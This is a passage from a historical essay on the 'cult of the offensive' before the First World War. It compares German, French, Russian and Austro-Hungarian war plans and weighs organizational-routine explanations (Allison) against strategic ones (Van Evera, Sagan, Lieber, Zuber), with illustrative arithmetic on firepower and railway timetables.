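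German politicians sometimes refused the army's demands. Stein points out that they turned down the elder Moltke's calls for preventive war in 1875 and 1887. Schlieffen probably lost his post for making a similar demand in 1905. For most of the period, politicians also kept the army smaller than the General Staff wanted. They gave up control only over operations, as if the choice of a route through Belgium were a technical matter.

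### France: attack as a defence of the professional army

French officers, unlike German ones, had a domestic reason to favour attack. Since the fall of Napoleon most of them had been monarchists or Bonapartists, and republican politicians feared a coup. The officers feared that the republicans would shorten military service so much that France would lose its professional army. During this dispute Georges Gilbert, a captain who wrote on strategy, argued for an offensive war. Both sides accepted that only long-serving troops could attack, so officers who wanted long service had a strong incentive to believe that France could win only by attacking.

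For a while they had little need of this argument. Léon Gambetta and Charles de Freycinet, two of the civilians who managed the army before the Dreyfus Affair, persuaded it to accept three-year service. The affair ended this cooperation, because republicans concluded that the army answered to nobody and officers thought politicians were meddling in the army's internal affairs. A new Radical government made Louis André minister of war. According to Snyder, André chose commanders for their politics and restricted officers' power to punish their men. He also cut service to two years and wanted reservists to play a larger part in war plans.

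Some younger officers around Colonel Louis Loyzeaux de Grandmaison, nicknamed the Young Turks, revived Gilbert's ideas. They called for relentless attack by professional troops and had little faith in reservists. Gilbert had also claimed that attacking "doubles the energy of the troops", and by this reasoning a defensive plan would waste the army's best quality.

General Victor-Constant Michel, the commander-in-chief whom the Radicals had appointed, proposed instead to defend a line along the Belgian border and to use reservists to hold it. This made military sense, since the main German attack did come through Belgium. But if reservists could hold the most important part of the front, the case for long service was much weaker. Joffre and other senior officers used the Young Turks' doctrine to attack Michel's plan, and in 1911 they got him dismissed. Joffre succeeded him, made the offensive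 the General Staff's official doctrine, and in 1913 won back three-year service.

Plan XVII followed from this change. Joffre gave up Michel's idea of waiting behind the Belgian border and assembled the army so that it could attack, although he left himself free to decide where. He told an audience in 1912 that the army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Van Evera notes that he was less sure in his memoirs, where he described a somewhat unreasoned cult and mystique of the offensive. According to *Unjustly Accused*, an article about Foch, just over 210,000 French soldiers were dead, wounded or missing by the end of August 1914, after less than two weeks of real fighting. They included 4,778 officers, a tenth of the army's total. Because so many troops had gone into the attack, France had too few left to meet the German right wing.

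Snyder's account of Michel's fall is persuasive, but the timing also fits an explanation based on the threat from Germany. The army had distrusted the Radicals for about a decade before 1911. That year, Germany sent a warship to Agadir in Morocco, causing a serious crisis with France. Germany then enlarged its army through laws in 1912 and 1913, which gave France a clear reason to lengthen military service regardless of how officers felt about André. The army also did not have to force the offensive on all the politicians. Armand Fallières, the president of the republic, said that only the offensive was "suited to the temperament of French soldiers".

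Professional officers could evidently look down on reservists without having been through anything like the Dreyfus Affair. Stein describes two Prussian war ministers, Heinrich von Goßler and Karl von Einem, who thought reservists would water down the regular army. But when the ministry refused Schlieffen a larger standing army, he asked for more reserve units to help carry out his attack. The French claim that only long-serving regulars could attack was therefore open to doubt at the time, and an army with no stake in the quarrel over service might have examined it more closely.

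### Foch's arithmetic

Foch tried to prove that better guns help the attacker, but his proof, which Van Evera takes from a history by Theodore Ropp, left out accuracy. The omission matters more if defenders in trenches can shoot much more accurately than the attackers.

Let his 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders each fire *r* shots a minute, and suppose that a fraction *a* of the attackers' shots hit somebody, and a fraction *d* of the defenders' shots. Each minute the attackers inflict 2,000*ra* casualties and suffer 1,000*rd*. The difference is

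*r* × (2,000*a* − 1,000*d*).

If *d* is more than twice *a*, the expression in brackets is negative, so the attackers lose more men than the defenders, and raising *r* widens the gap. Whether faster fire helps the attacker depends entirely on accuracy.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the attackers need five minutes to cross the open ground, one defender's shot in fifty hits, and one attacker's shot in five hundred hits. If each man fires once a minute, the attackers lose about 100 men on the way, the defenders lose about 20, and 95 percent of the attackers reach the trench. If each man fires ten times a minute, the attackers lose about 900 and the defenders about 150, allowing for the men who fall and stop firing. Barely more than half of the attackers then reach the trench, and many units would have stopped or run before that point.

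An attacker can improve his odds if his artillery forces the defenders to keep their heads down, since *d* then falls. Many officers hoped for this, and it is a much better argument than Foch's. But it requires guns and shells in the right place, which having more riflemen does not guarantee. *Unjustly Accused* argues that historians have been too quick to blame Foch for the French disasters of 1914. He may well deserve this defence. One teacher's bad calculation cannot explain why Joffre's colleagues got rid of Michel, since they would have had the same reasons to do so if Foch had got his sums right.

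### Russia: two factions and two offensives

In Russia the argument was mostly about whom to attack. Mobilization schedule 18 of 1910 was defensive because the General Staff worried that Turkey or even Japan might attack as well, and because it thought modern frontier forts would cost too much. General Mikhail Alekseev, of the Kiev military district, wanted to strike at Austria-Hungary and take Budapest and then Vienna. General Yuri Danilov, the General Staff's quartermaster-general, wanted to strike at East Prussia, arguing that Russia would have about sixty days while most of the German army was busy in France. Sergeev counts both men among the critics of schedule 18, but Snyder credits Danilov with the plan.

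If Snyder is right, the same pessimism led Danilov to recommend defence in 1910 and attack a few years later. He did not think Russia could stand up to Germany without France, so he first wanted to stay back and later wanted to attack early, before the Germans could knock France out of the war. Alekseev favoured an offensive against Austria because he was confident that Russia could beat the Austrians easily while still holding off the Germans.

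Each man's job and friends reinforced his opinions. Alekseev was responsible for the Austrian front, and most of the field commanders supported him, as did Grand Duke Nicholas. Danilov was overseeing the closer alliance with France. He had the support of the General Staff and of General Yakov Zhilinsky, who had made the arrangements with Joffre. Snyder writes that the regional commanders liked Alekseev's plan because it called for an offensive over flat country. They complained that the defensive plan of 1910 had no clear objective and that an attack on East Prussia meant difficult manoeuvres against a well-prepared enemy.

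The generals met in February 1912, by the Russian calendar, and gave both men an offensive in the resulting plan, schedule 19. According to Sergeev, Russian intelligence credited Austria-Hungary with 625 to 673 battalions against the 728 that Russia would have on the Austrian front, a Russian lead of about 8 to 16 percent. In East Prussia the Russians went into the opening battles of 1914 with seventeen and a half infantry divisions against fifteen German ones, although they had far more cavalry. These were thin margins for an attacker who had to advance beyond his own railways. Russia could not have sent every man to one front, because it needed to guard the other, but it could have guarded that front with fewer troops by staying on the defensive there.

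Weak civilian control, which Snyder blames for the double offensive, may not be the whole explanation. The Russians may simply have thought both attacks would work. Sergeev reports that the high command trusted in its numbers against Austria-Hungary and expected the French to keep most of the German army busy. He also notes that Russian historians put more emphasis on the promises to France, while British and American historians stress rivalry and mistakes among Russia's leaders. The promises did matter, but neither variant of schedule 19 included the early advance from Russian Poland towards Berlin that the French constantly asked for. In 1914 the Russians lost badly in East Prussia but won in Galicia, so Alekseev's attack cannot have been hopelessly short of men.

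The quarrel continued after 1912. General Nikolai Kliuev, chief of staff of the Warsaw district, kept arguing for more troops against Austria-Hungary and no attack on East Prussia, and the General Staff moved him to the Caucasus. Others still disagreed with the plan, so in April 1914 the General Staff held a large war game in Kiev to win them over. In 1911 Grand Duke Nicholas, who did not want generals to sit an examination, had persuaded the tsar to cancel an earlier game meant to test the plan and its commanders.

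Halstead describes the Kiev game as internal messaging. Play began on the tenth day after mobilization, with five German corps in East Prussia. The Germans attacked the Russian First Army and almost defeated it, while the Second Army was too far away to help. Then the British landed in France, three German corps had to leave for the west, and the Russians could attack. The Galician half of the game went as planned. The directors took the result as confirmation of the plan, although the organizers had arranged the rescue that the Russians needed in the north. Halstead also corrects a popular story that the game gave warning of the coming disaster among the Masurian Lakes. The players did not try the invasion that led to it, because the Germans attacked first.

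Snyder sees the same reasoning in the way Russia invaded East Prussia in August 1914 as in the German drafts. Danilov started from what the alliance needed and then assumed the army could do it. He believed that France would fall unless Russia won quickly, so he accepted a risky advance in two separate pincers, which the Germans defeated.

### Interest, simplification and rivalry

The German plan is poor evidence for the idea that armies adopt offensive plans to grow. Until 1912 the War Ministry resisted a large expansion, partly because it feared for the quality of the troops. Moltke and his subordinate Erich Ludendorff began to demand one only when Russian rearmament was making their plan unworkable, so the demand for men resulted from the plan. Simplification is a better explanation of the German case. The General Staff reduced a war against two great powers to one problem that it could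 timetable, and did not plan the rest. Its autonomy surely helped, since no minister was going to question the omission.

Organizational interest explains much more in France, where officers stood to lose the army they knew if Michel was right about reservists. But they got their opportunity only because of the threat from Germany from 1911 onward. In Russia, unresolved rivalry explains why there were two offensives, but not why each faction wanted to attack. The Russian field commanders' dislike of a plan with no clear objective looks much like the wish for predictability in Posen's theory.

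In *The "Cult of the Offensive" Revisited* (2002), the American historian Antulio Echevarria disputes the general picture of officers who ignored modern firepower. He argues that military thinkers before 1914 understood how hard it had become to cross open ground under fire and worked seriously on ways to do it. The German army provides good evidence for this. It issued new infantry regulations in 1906 and gave junior commanders more freedom to decide how to carry out their orders. Stein cites a comparative study by Dieter Storz, who found that the German leadership cared above all about military efficiency. Stein thinks officers stressed morale and will in response to the new weapons, because they saw no other way through the uncertainty those weapons had created. Yet he also accepts that a real cult of the offensive took hold in Germany and elsewhere.

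Echevarria's point weakens Van Evera's picture of wilful blindness more than it weakens Snyder's account of the German plan. A staff can study machine guns carefully, train its infantry well, and still choose a campaign it cannot supply or finish. The main weakness in Schlieffen's war games was that the French could move troops by rail faster than the Germans could march, and better infantry tactics would not have changed that.

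## Why the mobilization plans were hard to change in a crisis

A defensive plan can be as rigid as an offensive one. If Moltke had planned to hold the Rhine and wait, he would still have needed thousands of trains to get his army there, and he would still have had trouble sending it elsewhere on 1 August 1914. The armies' preference for attack therefore does not by itself explain why monarchs and ministers found the plans so hard to change. One explanation is that armies ran on procedures that nobody could rewrite in a few days. Van Evera argues instead that officers could have prepared alternatives but did not, because they believed in attack and thought the alternatives dangerous.

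### What a railway timetable fixes

One German army corps filled 6,010 wagons in 140 trains, and its supplies needed about as many trains again, according to the historian Barbara Tuchman in *The Guns of August* (1962). Germany had some forty corps. As an invented example, suppose three corps share a line that can carry 48 trains a day in each direction, or one every half hour. Without its supplies, each corps fills the line for about three days, so all three take nearly nine. If a minister wants to add a fourth corps at the last moment, it must either wait until the others have gone or delay them.

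Wagons cause a less obvious problem. No army has enough of them to load everybody at once, so each train has to unload, come back empty and fetch another unit. The number of trains in circulation on a line is

trains per day × days per round trip.

To run 48 trains a day with a two-day round trip, the line needs 96 trains. If the government then picks a frontier twice as far away, the round trip takes four days and the line needs 192. The extra 96 would probably have to come from a corps whose orders haven't changed, which would make that corps late.

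Planners also had to arrange the trains in an order that suited the stations where the troops got off. Horses and guns needed ramps, engines needed water, and infantry could not fight for long without its ammunition columns. An order that suited a small station in Lorraine might have been useless in Poland. Trains heading east would also have had to cross the westbound traffic at the junctions.

These difficulties come from the railway itself, so even a brilliant and flexible staff would have faced them. They explain why a plan was hard to change once the trains were moving, but not why an army had only one timetable. A staff with two current timetables can choose between them until the first trains leave, and the German staff had two until 1913.

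### Leaders choose among procedures that exist

The political scientist Graham Allison developed the best-known version of the explanation based on organizational routines. He applied it to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States blockaded the island. *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow 1999) revised his 1971 book and kept its three models of how governments act. Model I treats a government as a single person choosing the best means to an end, and Model III treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials. Model II, which applies most directly to mobilization, treats a government's actions as the output of large organizations following their procedures.

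In Model II, no central authority can make every important decision in a large organization, so its leaders divide the work among units and give each unit the power to do its share. Each unit writes rules simple enough for ordinary people to learn. A program is a set of rehearsed rules that produces one particular action, such as mobilizing a corps. The programs a unit has ready make up its repertoire, which is always small. Nobody can substantially change a program once a situation arises, and programs matter more as the action gets more complex and involves more people.

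Leaders can therefore only start one program instead of another, start a familiar program in a new setting, or start several at once. A minister who urgently needs something that no unit has rehearsed will probably get the closest thing that one has. Over a longer period, leaders can create new organizations or change old ones by altering budgets, rewards and personnel, but few politicians stay in office long enough to do so.

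Allison and Zelikow also explain that repertoires are so small because organizations prepare for a few standard scenarios instead of working out the probabilities of many possible futures. For example, before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American army commander in Hawaii received a warning of war and had three alert programs to choose from. He thought the danger of attack was in Southeast Asia, so he chose the program against sabotage. His men parked the aircraft close together to make them easier to guard and kept the anti-aircraft ammunition locked in bunkers. This made the base more vulnerable to an attack from the air.

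Organizations that follow routines do better on average than those that improvise every time, but routines work worst in rare and important cases, such as a crisis among five great powers. A general who told his sovereign that only the prepared plan would work may have been sincere. An organization that exists to provide one option tends to produce estimates that favour it, and its members usually think that arguing for it is their job.

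Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, applied the same idea to how wars begin. Diplomats in a crisis often want the army to do something limited, such as moving a few corps as a warning and then stopping. But the mobilization procedures of 1914 were built to assemble the largest possible army in the shortest possible time, and they offered very few limited options.

### Options that officers left out on purpose

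Van Evera accepts that the plans were inflexible but traces this to the cult of the offensive. One of the three parts of his argument concerns the plans' scope. If attack is strong, Russia would be wise to mobilize against Germany whenever it mobilizes against Austria-Hungary, because an unguarded frontier invites invasion. By the same reasoning, Germany would be wise to attack France whenever it fights Russia. Planners who had understood that the defence was strong would have favoured limited, flexible plans for a single frontier.

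The plans were also hard to change because some alternatives had never been prepared. Officers developed only the plans they thought prudent to use. A spare plan also carries a risk, since a minister who knows about it may order it. If the Russian staff thought a mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone would be disastrous, it had a reason not to prepare one.

A last-minute change might leave an army in confusion for a week, and generals who believed in attack thought a neighbour could conquer a lot of territory in that time. They therefore warned civilians that any departure from the plan was very dangerous, and the civilians had to take the warning seriously. This belief in attack gave planners more power over statesmen, even where the timetable was no more rigid than before.

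In *Causes of War*, Van Evera later counted seven major wars since 1740, including the First World War, that plausibly resulted from dangers created by real or imagined advantages to moving first.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that a ruler in July 1914 would have only one war plan and that a general would warn him against changing it, so the warning alone cannot show which account is right.

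Whether an army had previously had a second plan is more useful evidence of why it lacked one. We would expect an army without the time or skill to prepare a second plan never to have had one, whereas an army that thought a second plan imprudent might have prepared one, kept it for years and then thrown it away.

Who objected to a change is also evidence of whether routines or a belief in attack stood in the way. If routines were the obstacle, the railway officers should have objected, even when the commander wanted the change. If belief in attack was the obstacle, the commander should have objected, and the railway officers may have thought the change possible. The test is imperfect because railway officers belonged to the same general staffs and had absorbed many of the same ideas, but it is still better than relying on what the generals told their sovereigns.

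### Moltke's refusal on 1 August

On the afternoon of 1 August, the Kaiser had just ordered mobilization when a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, his ambassador in London. Lichnowsky believed that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was offering to keep France neutral. The Kaiser thought he could now fight only Russia and told Moltke to march the whole army east. In Tuchman's version, which Van Evera uses, Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the Kaiser would have "a disorganized mob of armed men" with no supply arrangements.

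Moltke was probably right about the whole army. But the main troop trains were not due to leave for the frontiers until about 6 August, so hardly any would have had to turn round. His difficulty was that he had no current timetable for the east, because he had cancelled the eastern deployment plan the year before.

The Kaiser did get part of what he wanted. He stopped a division that was about to enter Luxembourg to secure its railways, although a small party had already crossed the border and had to come back. He also telegraphed King George V that for technical reasons the mobilization had to go ahead on both fronts, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. Later that evening it became clear that Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey, and the Kaiser told Moltke to carry on. The halt shows that the army could have gone to the western frontier and waited there,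 at least for a while, although the plan to seize Liège left little time.

Hermann von Staabs, a general who had headed the staff's railway section, later published a book disputing Moltke's answer. In Tuchman's account, he used charts to show that the railways could have moved four of Germany's seven western armies to the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. The charts are limited evidence, because Staabs was writing more than ten years later, partly to defend the railway section's reputation, and nobody could test them. His plan also sent only part of the army east, while the Kaiser had asked for all of it to go. Moltke may have been right that he could not move the whole army, even if Staabs was right that he could have moved enough of it to be useful.

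The cancellation of the eastern plan in 1913 is better evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's memory. The German staff had kept the plan up to date for years, so it was clearly able to. Moltke dropped the plan because he did not expect to use it. According to Van Evera, German planners assumed that France would attack if Germany fought Russia. Germany made the same argument in its declaration of war on France, saying that it could not leave France "the choice of the moment".

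A German planner could expect France to fight, whether or not he believed in the power of attack, because France had promised Russia that it would. Some French officers also welcomed the prospect. Van Evera notes that the French General Staff judged in 1912 that a war over the Balkans would favour France and its partners, because Serbia would tie down Austrian troops. But a German planner who expected a French attack could still have planned to hold it with a small force and send most of the army east. He would reject that plan only if he thought the small force would lose, or if he thought a quick victory over France was worth more than anything he could win in Russia. Van Evera's explanation, that planners believed in the power of attack, accounts for this choice well, and much better than the alliance alone does.

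Allison's model explains less about 1913, but it is still relevant. Staffs had to revise each deployment plan every year as units and track changed, so a busy railway section would have welcomed having one fewer. Organizations often stop preparing for the case they least expect, but the staff's beliefs about the next war determined which case that was. Once the plan was gone, the Kaiser was in the position Allison describes, because no official in Berlin could have produced an eastern timetable that evening.

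### Russia's partial mobilization

Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, wanted to pressure Austria-Hungary without alarming Germany, so he proposed mobilizing only the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the General Staff for only a few months, did not object at first. On 28 July the government announced that partial mobilization would begin the next day.

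Yanushkevich's own staff then told him that a partial mobilization would not work. General Anton Denikin later called it a "pure improvisation", since there was no plan for it. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, warned the tsar that after a partial mobilization it would take a long time to restore normal conditions for a further one. Yanushkevich went further and told Sazonov that general mobilization "could not be put into operation" once the partial one had started.

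A railway planner would worry that reservists, engines and wagons sent south for Russia's partial mobilization would be in the wrong place when the order came to mobilize in the north as well. The Warsaw district was a further problem because it bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Leaving it out would keep part of the army meant to fight Austria-Hungary unmobilized, but including it would do little to reassure Germany.

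On 29 July the tsar approved general mobilization, but that evening, after a telegram from the Kaiser, he stopped the order before it went out and settled for partial mobilization. The generals had convinced Sazonov by the afternoon of 30 July, when he persuaded the tsar to order general mobilization after all.

The tsar ordered a partial mobilization and it began, so Allison and Zelikow go too far when they write that he could choose only full mobilization or none. His army could call up men in four districts, but it had no tested way to do this and then expand to the rest of the country without disorder. This still fits the general model.

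Van Evera admits that there is little direct evidence about why the Russian staff had no plan for partial mobilization. He infers the reason from what officers said on related subjects. Russian officers heard warlike talk in Germany, including public lectures on the coming war with Russia, and they knew that some Germans wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had also told the German parliament in 1912 that Germany would come to Austria-Hungary's aid if a third party attacked it. The Russians concluded that a war with Austria-Hungary would mean a war with Germany, and that they should mobilize first.

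Yanushkevich's later explanation supports this. He said partial mobilization would have left the German front open and might have brought "a terrible disaster". This is a strategic reason, whereas the one he gave Sazonov during the crisis was mostly about procedure. He may have believed both. But a general with a strategic objection has a good motive to present it as a technical one, because a foreign minister is less able to dispute claims about rolling stock than claims about German intentions. Van Evera cites research by the historian L. C. F. Turner suggesting that Russian officers did exaggerate the difficulties, but also refers readers to Dominic Lieven, who takes a different view.

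An earlier crisis weakens Van Evera's inference. In November 1912, during the First Balkan War, the war minister, Sukhomlinov, wanted to mobilize the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district against Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, talked the tsar out of it. If Sukhomlinov was ready to mobilize on one front, it is hard to believe that the whole army had ruled this out as imprudent. The army may have lacked a plan for it in 1914 simply because nobody had ordered the staff to prepare one.

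In Russia, both the mobilization specialists and the strategists objected, so knowing who objected does not help us choose between the two accounts. Russia probably had both problems. The technical obstacle was real, since there was no plan and a bad start would have harmed the general mobilization. Fear of Germany made that harm seem intolerable. A staff that expected several quiet weeks on the German frontier could have accepted some confusion and sorted it out later.

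### Conrad's movable reserve

Austria-Hungary is the most useful of the three cases because Conrad had tried to avoid the problem. In Allison's terms, he had put two programs into the repertoire, one sending his reserve, B-Group, south against Serbia and the other sending it northeast against Russia. He had reckoned that he needed to choose between them by about the fifth day of mobilization.

Conrad chose to send B-Group against Serbia. Russia had already begun preliminary measures when the troops set out, and many people in Vienna and Berlin expected the tsar to support the Serbs. On 31 July, with Russian general mobilization under way, Conrad asked his railway officers whether they could redirect B-Group to Galicia. They said that trying would cause chaos. B-Group therefore continued to the Serbian border, waited there, and later took trains to Galicia, at the opposite end of the empire.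 The Serbs drew some of its units into the fighting before they could leave, and much of the rest reached Galicia after the battles there had begun.

Conrad's plan had separate procedures for sending B-Group south and northeast, but none for turning it round after it had started south. Planners would have had to write that third procedure in peacetime, with its own train paths. This would have been difficult because A-Group needed the lines to Galicia first. B-Group would therefore have had to wait for those lines even if it had never gone south, so the detour probably delayed it less than the distances suggest.

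This is good evidence for the explanation from routines, because the commander had built a choice into the plan and wanted to change his mind, but the railway specialists stopped him. In Berlin, the commander refused to make the change, and a railway man later said it had been possible.

But faith in attack helps explain the original mistake. Van Evera describes a plan by Vienna and Berlin to smash Serbia and present Russia and its allies with a fait accompli before they could step in. The plan required a large force on the Serbian border at once, which gave Conrad a reason to commit B-Group early rather than hold it back until Russia's intentions were clear.

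The British historian Norman Stone blamed the railways less. He suspected that Conrad was so eager to punish Serbia that he sent B-Group south even after he had reason to expect Russia to fight, and that he later used the technical difficulties as an excuse. If Stone is right, the Austrian case looks more like the German one. But he would still have to explain why the railway officers let the wrong deployment continue to completion when the Germans were pleading for more troops against Russia, and the simplest answer is that they had no better timetable.

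### Allison's critics

In 1992 two articles challenged the theory behind this account. In the *American Political Science Review*, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected to the logic of Allison's models, arguing that simple rules need not produce simple or predictable behaviour, because a few rules in combination can generate many different responses. Chess programs are an example. They also thought that Allison focused too much on how routines restrict an organization, although routines and the division of labour let it do things that no individual could.

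This is a serious objection to any argument that infers an army was rigid merely because it followed procedures. Mass armies could not have existed without procedures, and Conrad's plan, which was also made of routines, was more flexible than Moltke's. The 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision* seems to accept much of this objection. Allison and Zelikow say that they materially revised the models, partly with the help of critics, and that Model II now emphasizes how organizations first enlarge capabilities and then constrain them.

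People can combine existing rules into new responses only if they have time and can change one part without disrupting the others. A chess program recalculates after every move, but a railway section in 1914 spent months preparing timetables on paper, and each train took a slot that no other train could use. Although Bendor and Hammond show that routines need not make an organization rigid, the answer Conrad got suggests that railway planners could not change these particular routines in a week.

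David Welch made a more empirical objection in the journal *International Security*. He doubted that routines had constrained leaders nearly as much as Allison claimed. Much of his evidence came from the missile crisis, supposedly Allison's best case, where President Kennedy and his advisers paid close attention to how the military carried out their orders. Allison and Zelikow concede that new evidence had shown several explanations in the first edition to be incorrect and others insufficient.

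The best reply to Welch is that a blockade is much easier to supervise than a mobilization. Kennedy's navy had to stop fairly few ships, and he could ask about individual ones. The German army had to move a few million men in about two weeks. Under Model II, programs should matter far more in the larger operation, so Welch's evidence from 1962 weakens the argument about 1914 less than it weakens the argument about Cuba.

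Welch's objection fits part of what happened in July 1914, because rulers could still interrupt a routine. The tsar held back a general mobilization that he had already approved, and the Kaiser stopped a division at the Luxembourg border. In both cases a short message was enough, because the army only had to stop what it was doing. Rulers could not get changes such as turning an army east or sending a reserve to Galicia, because these needed new timetables that their staffs would have had to write months earlier.

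## The objection that the plans were deliberate strategy and did not force the war

At the end of July 1914 no ruler could get a new railway timetable in time to use it. That matters less if governments wanted to carry out the plans they already had. Scott Sagan, Keir Lieber and Marc Trachtenberg have each argued something like this. Sagan thinks attack was a sensible way to protect allies, Lieber thinks German leaders expected a long war and chose it, and Trachtenberg thinks statesmen knew where mobilization would lead. Their arguments cannot simply be combined, because Lieber and Trachtenberg disagree sharply about how far Germany was to blame.

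### Attacking to save an ally

In *1914 Revisited*, Sagan (1986) accepted that armies have organizational reasons to prefer attack, but thought that Snyder and Van Evera had left out the political reasons (the blog Knowledge Should Be Free has a page-by-page summary). His main point is that states needed to attack to help their allies, because an army defending its own frontier does little for a partner hundreds of miles away. Serbia could not hold out alone, and Russia could help it only by attacking Austria-Hungary. France could help Russia only by attacking Germany, and Germany could help Austria-Hungary only by attacking Russia.

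Some invented figures make the point more exact. Suppose France has 60 divisions, and an attacker needs two divisions to beat each one that defends. Germany must then keep 30 divisions in the west to stop a French attack. If France will never attack, Germany can leave a thin screen there and send nearly all 30 against Russia. In general, an army of *F* divisions that may attack ties down

*F* ÷ *r*

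enemy divisions, where *r* is the number of attackers it takes to beat one defender. If machine guns raise *r* from two to three, the French still tie down 20 divisions. The threat helps Russia even if a French attack would fail. Sagan makes a related objection to the claim that defence was dominant in 1914. New weapons raised the ratio of forces an attacker needed, but an attacker who had that ratio could still win.

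His best evidence comes from 1938 and 1939, when France had a defensive strategy and allies in eastern Europe. France could not protect these allies from Hitler, and losing them left it less safe.

But an army that can attack ties down enemy troops whether or not it attacks in the first fortnight. France could have waited to attack until the Germans were committed elsewhere. Russia had a better reason to hurry, because it expected Germany to try to beat France in about six weeks. If Germany had planned to stay on the defensive in the west, though, Russia could have taken its time.

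The alliance argument is weakest for Germany. By Sagan's logic, the Germans should have attacked Russia, the power that threatened Austria-Hungary, yet they sent most of their army west. Sagan points to three circumstances to explain this. Russia mobilized slowly, so Germany might have time to beat France first. A sudden attack might capture the railway junction at Liège intact. And German leaders could not tell whether Britain would fight. The politicians hoped it would stay out, but the generals assumed it would join and wanted to win before British troops could do much. These circumstances made an attack on France look possible, but they do not explain why the staff preferred it to a defence in Alsace-Lorraine.

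Sagan also thinks that critics exaggerate how likely the attack was to fail. The Germans came close to Paris in September 1914, and he blames their defeat mainly on Moltke's decision to move forces to Alsace-Lorraine. Terence Holmes's work counts against this explanation. The Strategy Bridge reports that he found Moltke's right wing made up as large a share of his forces as Schlieffen's had, and was smaller only because the whole force was smaller. If Holmes is right, Moltke tried to carry out the plan with far too few men, rather than ruining a sound plan by strengthening the wrong wing.

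Snyder answered Sagan in the journal *International Security*, and Sagan replied. Harvard's Belfer Center lists their exchange as *The Origins of Offense & the Consequences of Counterforce*. Snyder had already conceded that Russia had sound reasons to attack one of its enemies, and he put more of the blame on the German staff. In a 2014 article quoted by The Strategy Bridge, he adds that Schlieffen's "unnecessarily demanding plan" was arguably the main cause of Germany's coming shortage of troops. Sagan starts from what governments wanted. A state that means to gain territory or rescue a partner cannot do so by staying behind its own forts, so he would ask about its aims before blaming its plan on bias.

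The events of 1914 seemed so urgent in 1986 because of the debate over counterforce, the strategy of aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces. Opponents of counterforce cited the July crisis as a warning against any strategy that rewards moving first. Sagan replied that the United States also had exposed allies, and that a force able only to retaliate might not protect them. Van Evera later granted that offensive forces can be needed to defend allies, but still held that states imagine an offensive advantage more often than they have one.

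### A long war foreseen

Sagan defends the German attack as a reasonable bet on a quick victory. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, concludes instead that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody, and that they went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent. In his view, they neither misjudged modern war nor attacked out of fear that an enemy would move first.

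Much of his evidence comes from the German historian Stig Förster. According to a summary of Lieber's article on the same blog, doubts about a quick victory persisted in the General Staff for decades. The elder Moltke thought Germany had lost the head start it had in 1870, because every power could now deploy quickly by rail. Schlieffen and the younger Moltke shared his worries. Senior officers wrote in internal papers that without a quick victory, the war would become a hugely expensive struggle of attrition. They wanted the opening attack to take as much ground as possible before that struggle began, and those who understood the danger best were among the keenest to fight.

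The younger Moltke's decision not to invade the Netherlands is especially good evidence that the plans were deliberate strategy, because it made his attack harder and Germany would need neutral Dutch ports only in a long war.

However, Moltke's fear of a long war does not show that the German government chose one. If it had knowingly chosen years of attrition, it would presumably have let him stockpile supplies. Van Evera quotes Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg as expecting "a brief storm". In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) reconstructs the chancellor's aims from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. On this account, Bethmann backed a local war in which Austria-Hungary would defeat Serbia, and accepted the risk of a continental war in the hope of splitting Russia from France and Britain. Historians dispute how reliable the diary is. If it is reliable, Bethmann was responsible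 for the risk he took, but he did not intend to fight the long continental war that followed.

Lieber grants that the generals hid many of their plans from the civilians, but argues that both groups believed a European war was inevitable and that Germany's chances were best in 1914. By 1911 or 1912, he says, German leaders were nearly certain that Britain would join in, so they did not expect to get the British neutrality they asked for in late July 1914. He also reports that officers in Berlin celebrated the news of Russian mobilization, because it would make a German attack look like self-defence.

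Snyder replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008), where the two argued over the theory as well as the evidence. Defensive realism holds that states mostly want security and often blunder into war because they frighten one another. Lieber thinks the German case better fits offensive realism, the theory that great powers try to dominate their region because that is the safest position. The history may not be so new, since historians have argued over Germany's intentions for a century. 1914-1918-online describes each consensus on the war's origins as fragile and short-lived.

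Förster's evidence weakens Van Evera's theory more than Snyder's, because Van Evera's depends on leaders having believed that attack would work. Snyder's requires only that the staff knew the objections to its plan and went on as though it had answered them, which is roughly what Förster found. Lieber can still argue that Germany's leaders wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. But if Snyder is right that Schlieffen's plan created much of the shortage of troops, the plan was part of the reason those leaders thought they had to fight soon.

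### Whether there was a Schlieffen Plan

Lieber also denies that Germany went to war with a bold plan for quick victory. Terence Zuber, a former American army officer, takes this claim furthest. In *The Schlieffen Plan reconsidered*, Zuber (1999) used files that were inaccessible in East Germany until reunification, and concluded that Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum was never a real war plan.

Besides the missing divisions, Zuber pointed to how the document had been handled. Schlieffen kept it among his private papers, his daughters had it after his death, and the military archives received it only in 1931. Moltke became chief of staff in 1906 but did not work on the memorandum until 1911, which would have been strangely slow if it were the army's main plan. Zuber thinks the Germans meant to wait for a French attack in Alsace-Lorraine and defeat it, and to go through Belgium only if the French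 did not come. On his reading, the Germans marched towards Paris in August 1914 because they were chasing the French after winning their first battles by more than they had expected. After the war, the surviving generals needed an excuse for losing the Battle of the Marne, so they described a perfect plan that Moltke and two other officers, all dead by then, had spoiled.

The generals had a motive to exaggerate, but that shows only that the plan was less perfect than they claimed. Zuber also says nobody ever played a war game of the plan, which is hard to reconcile with the game Schlieffen played with his senior officers in 1905.

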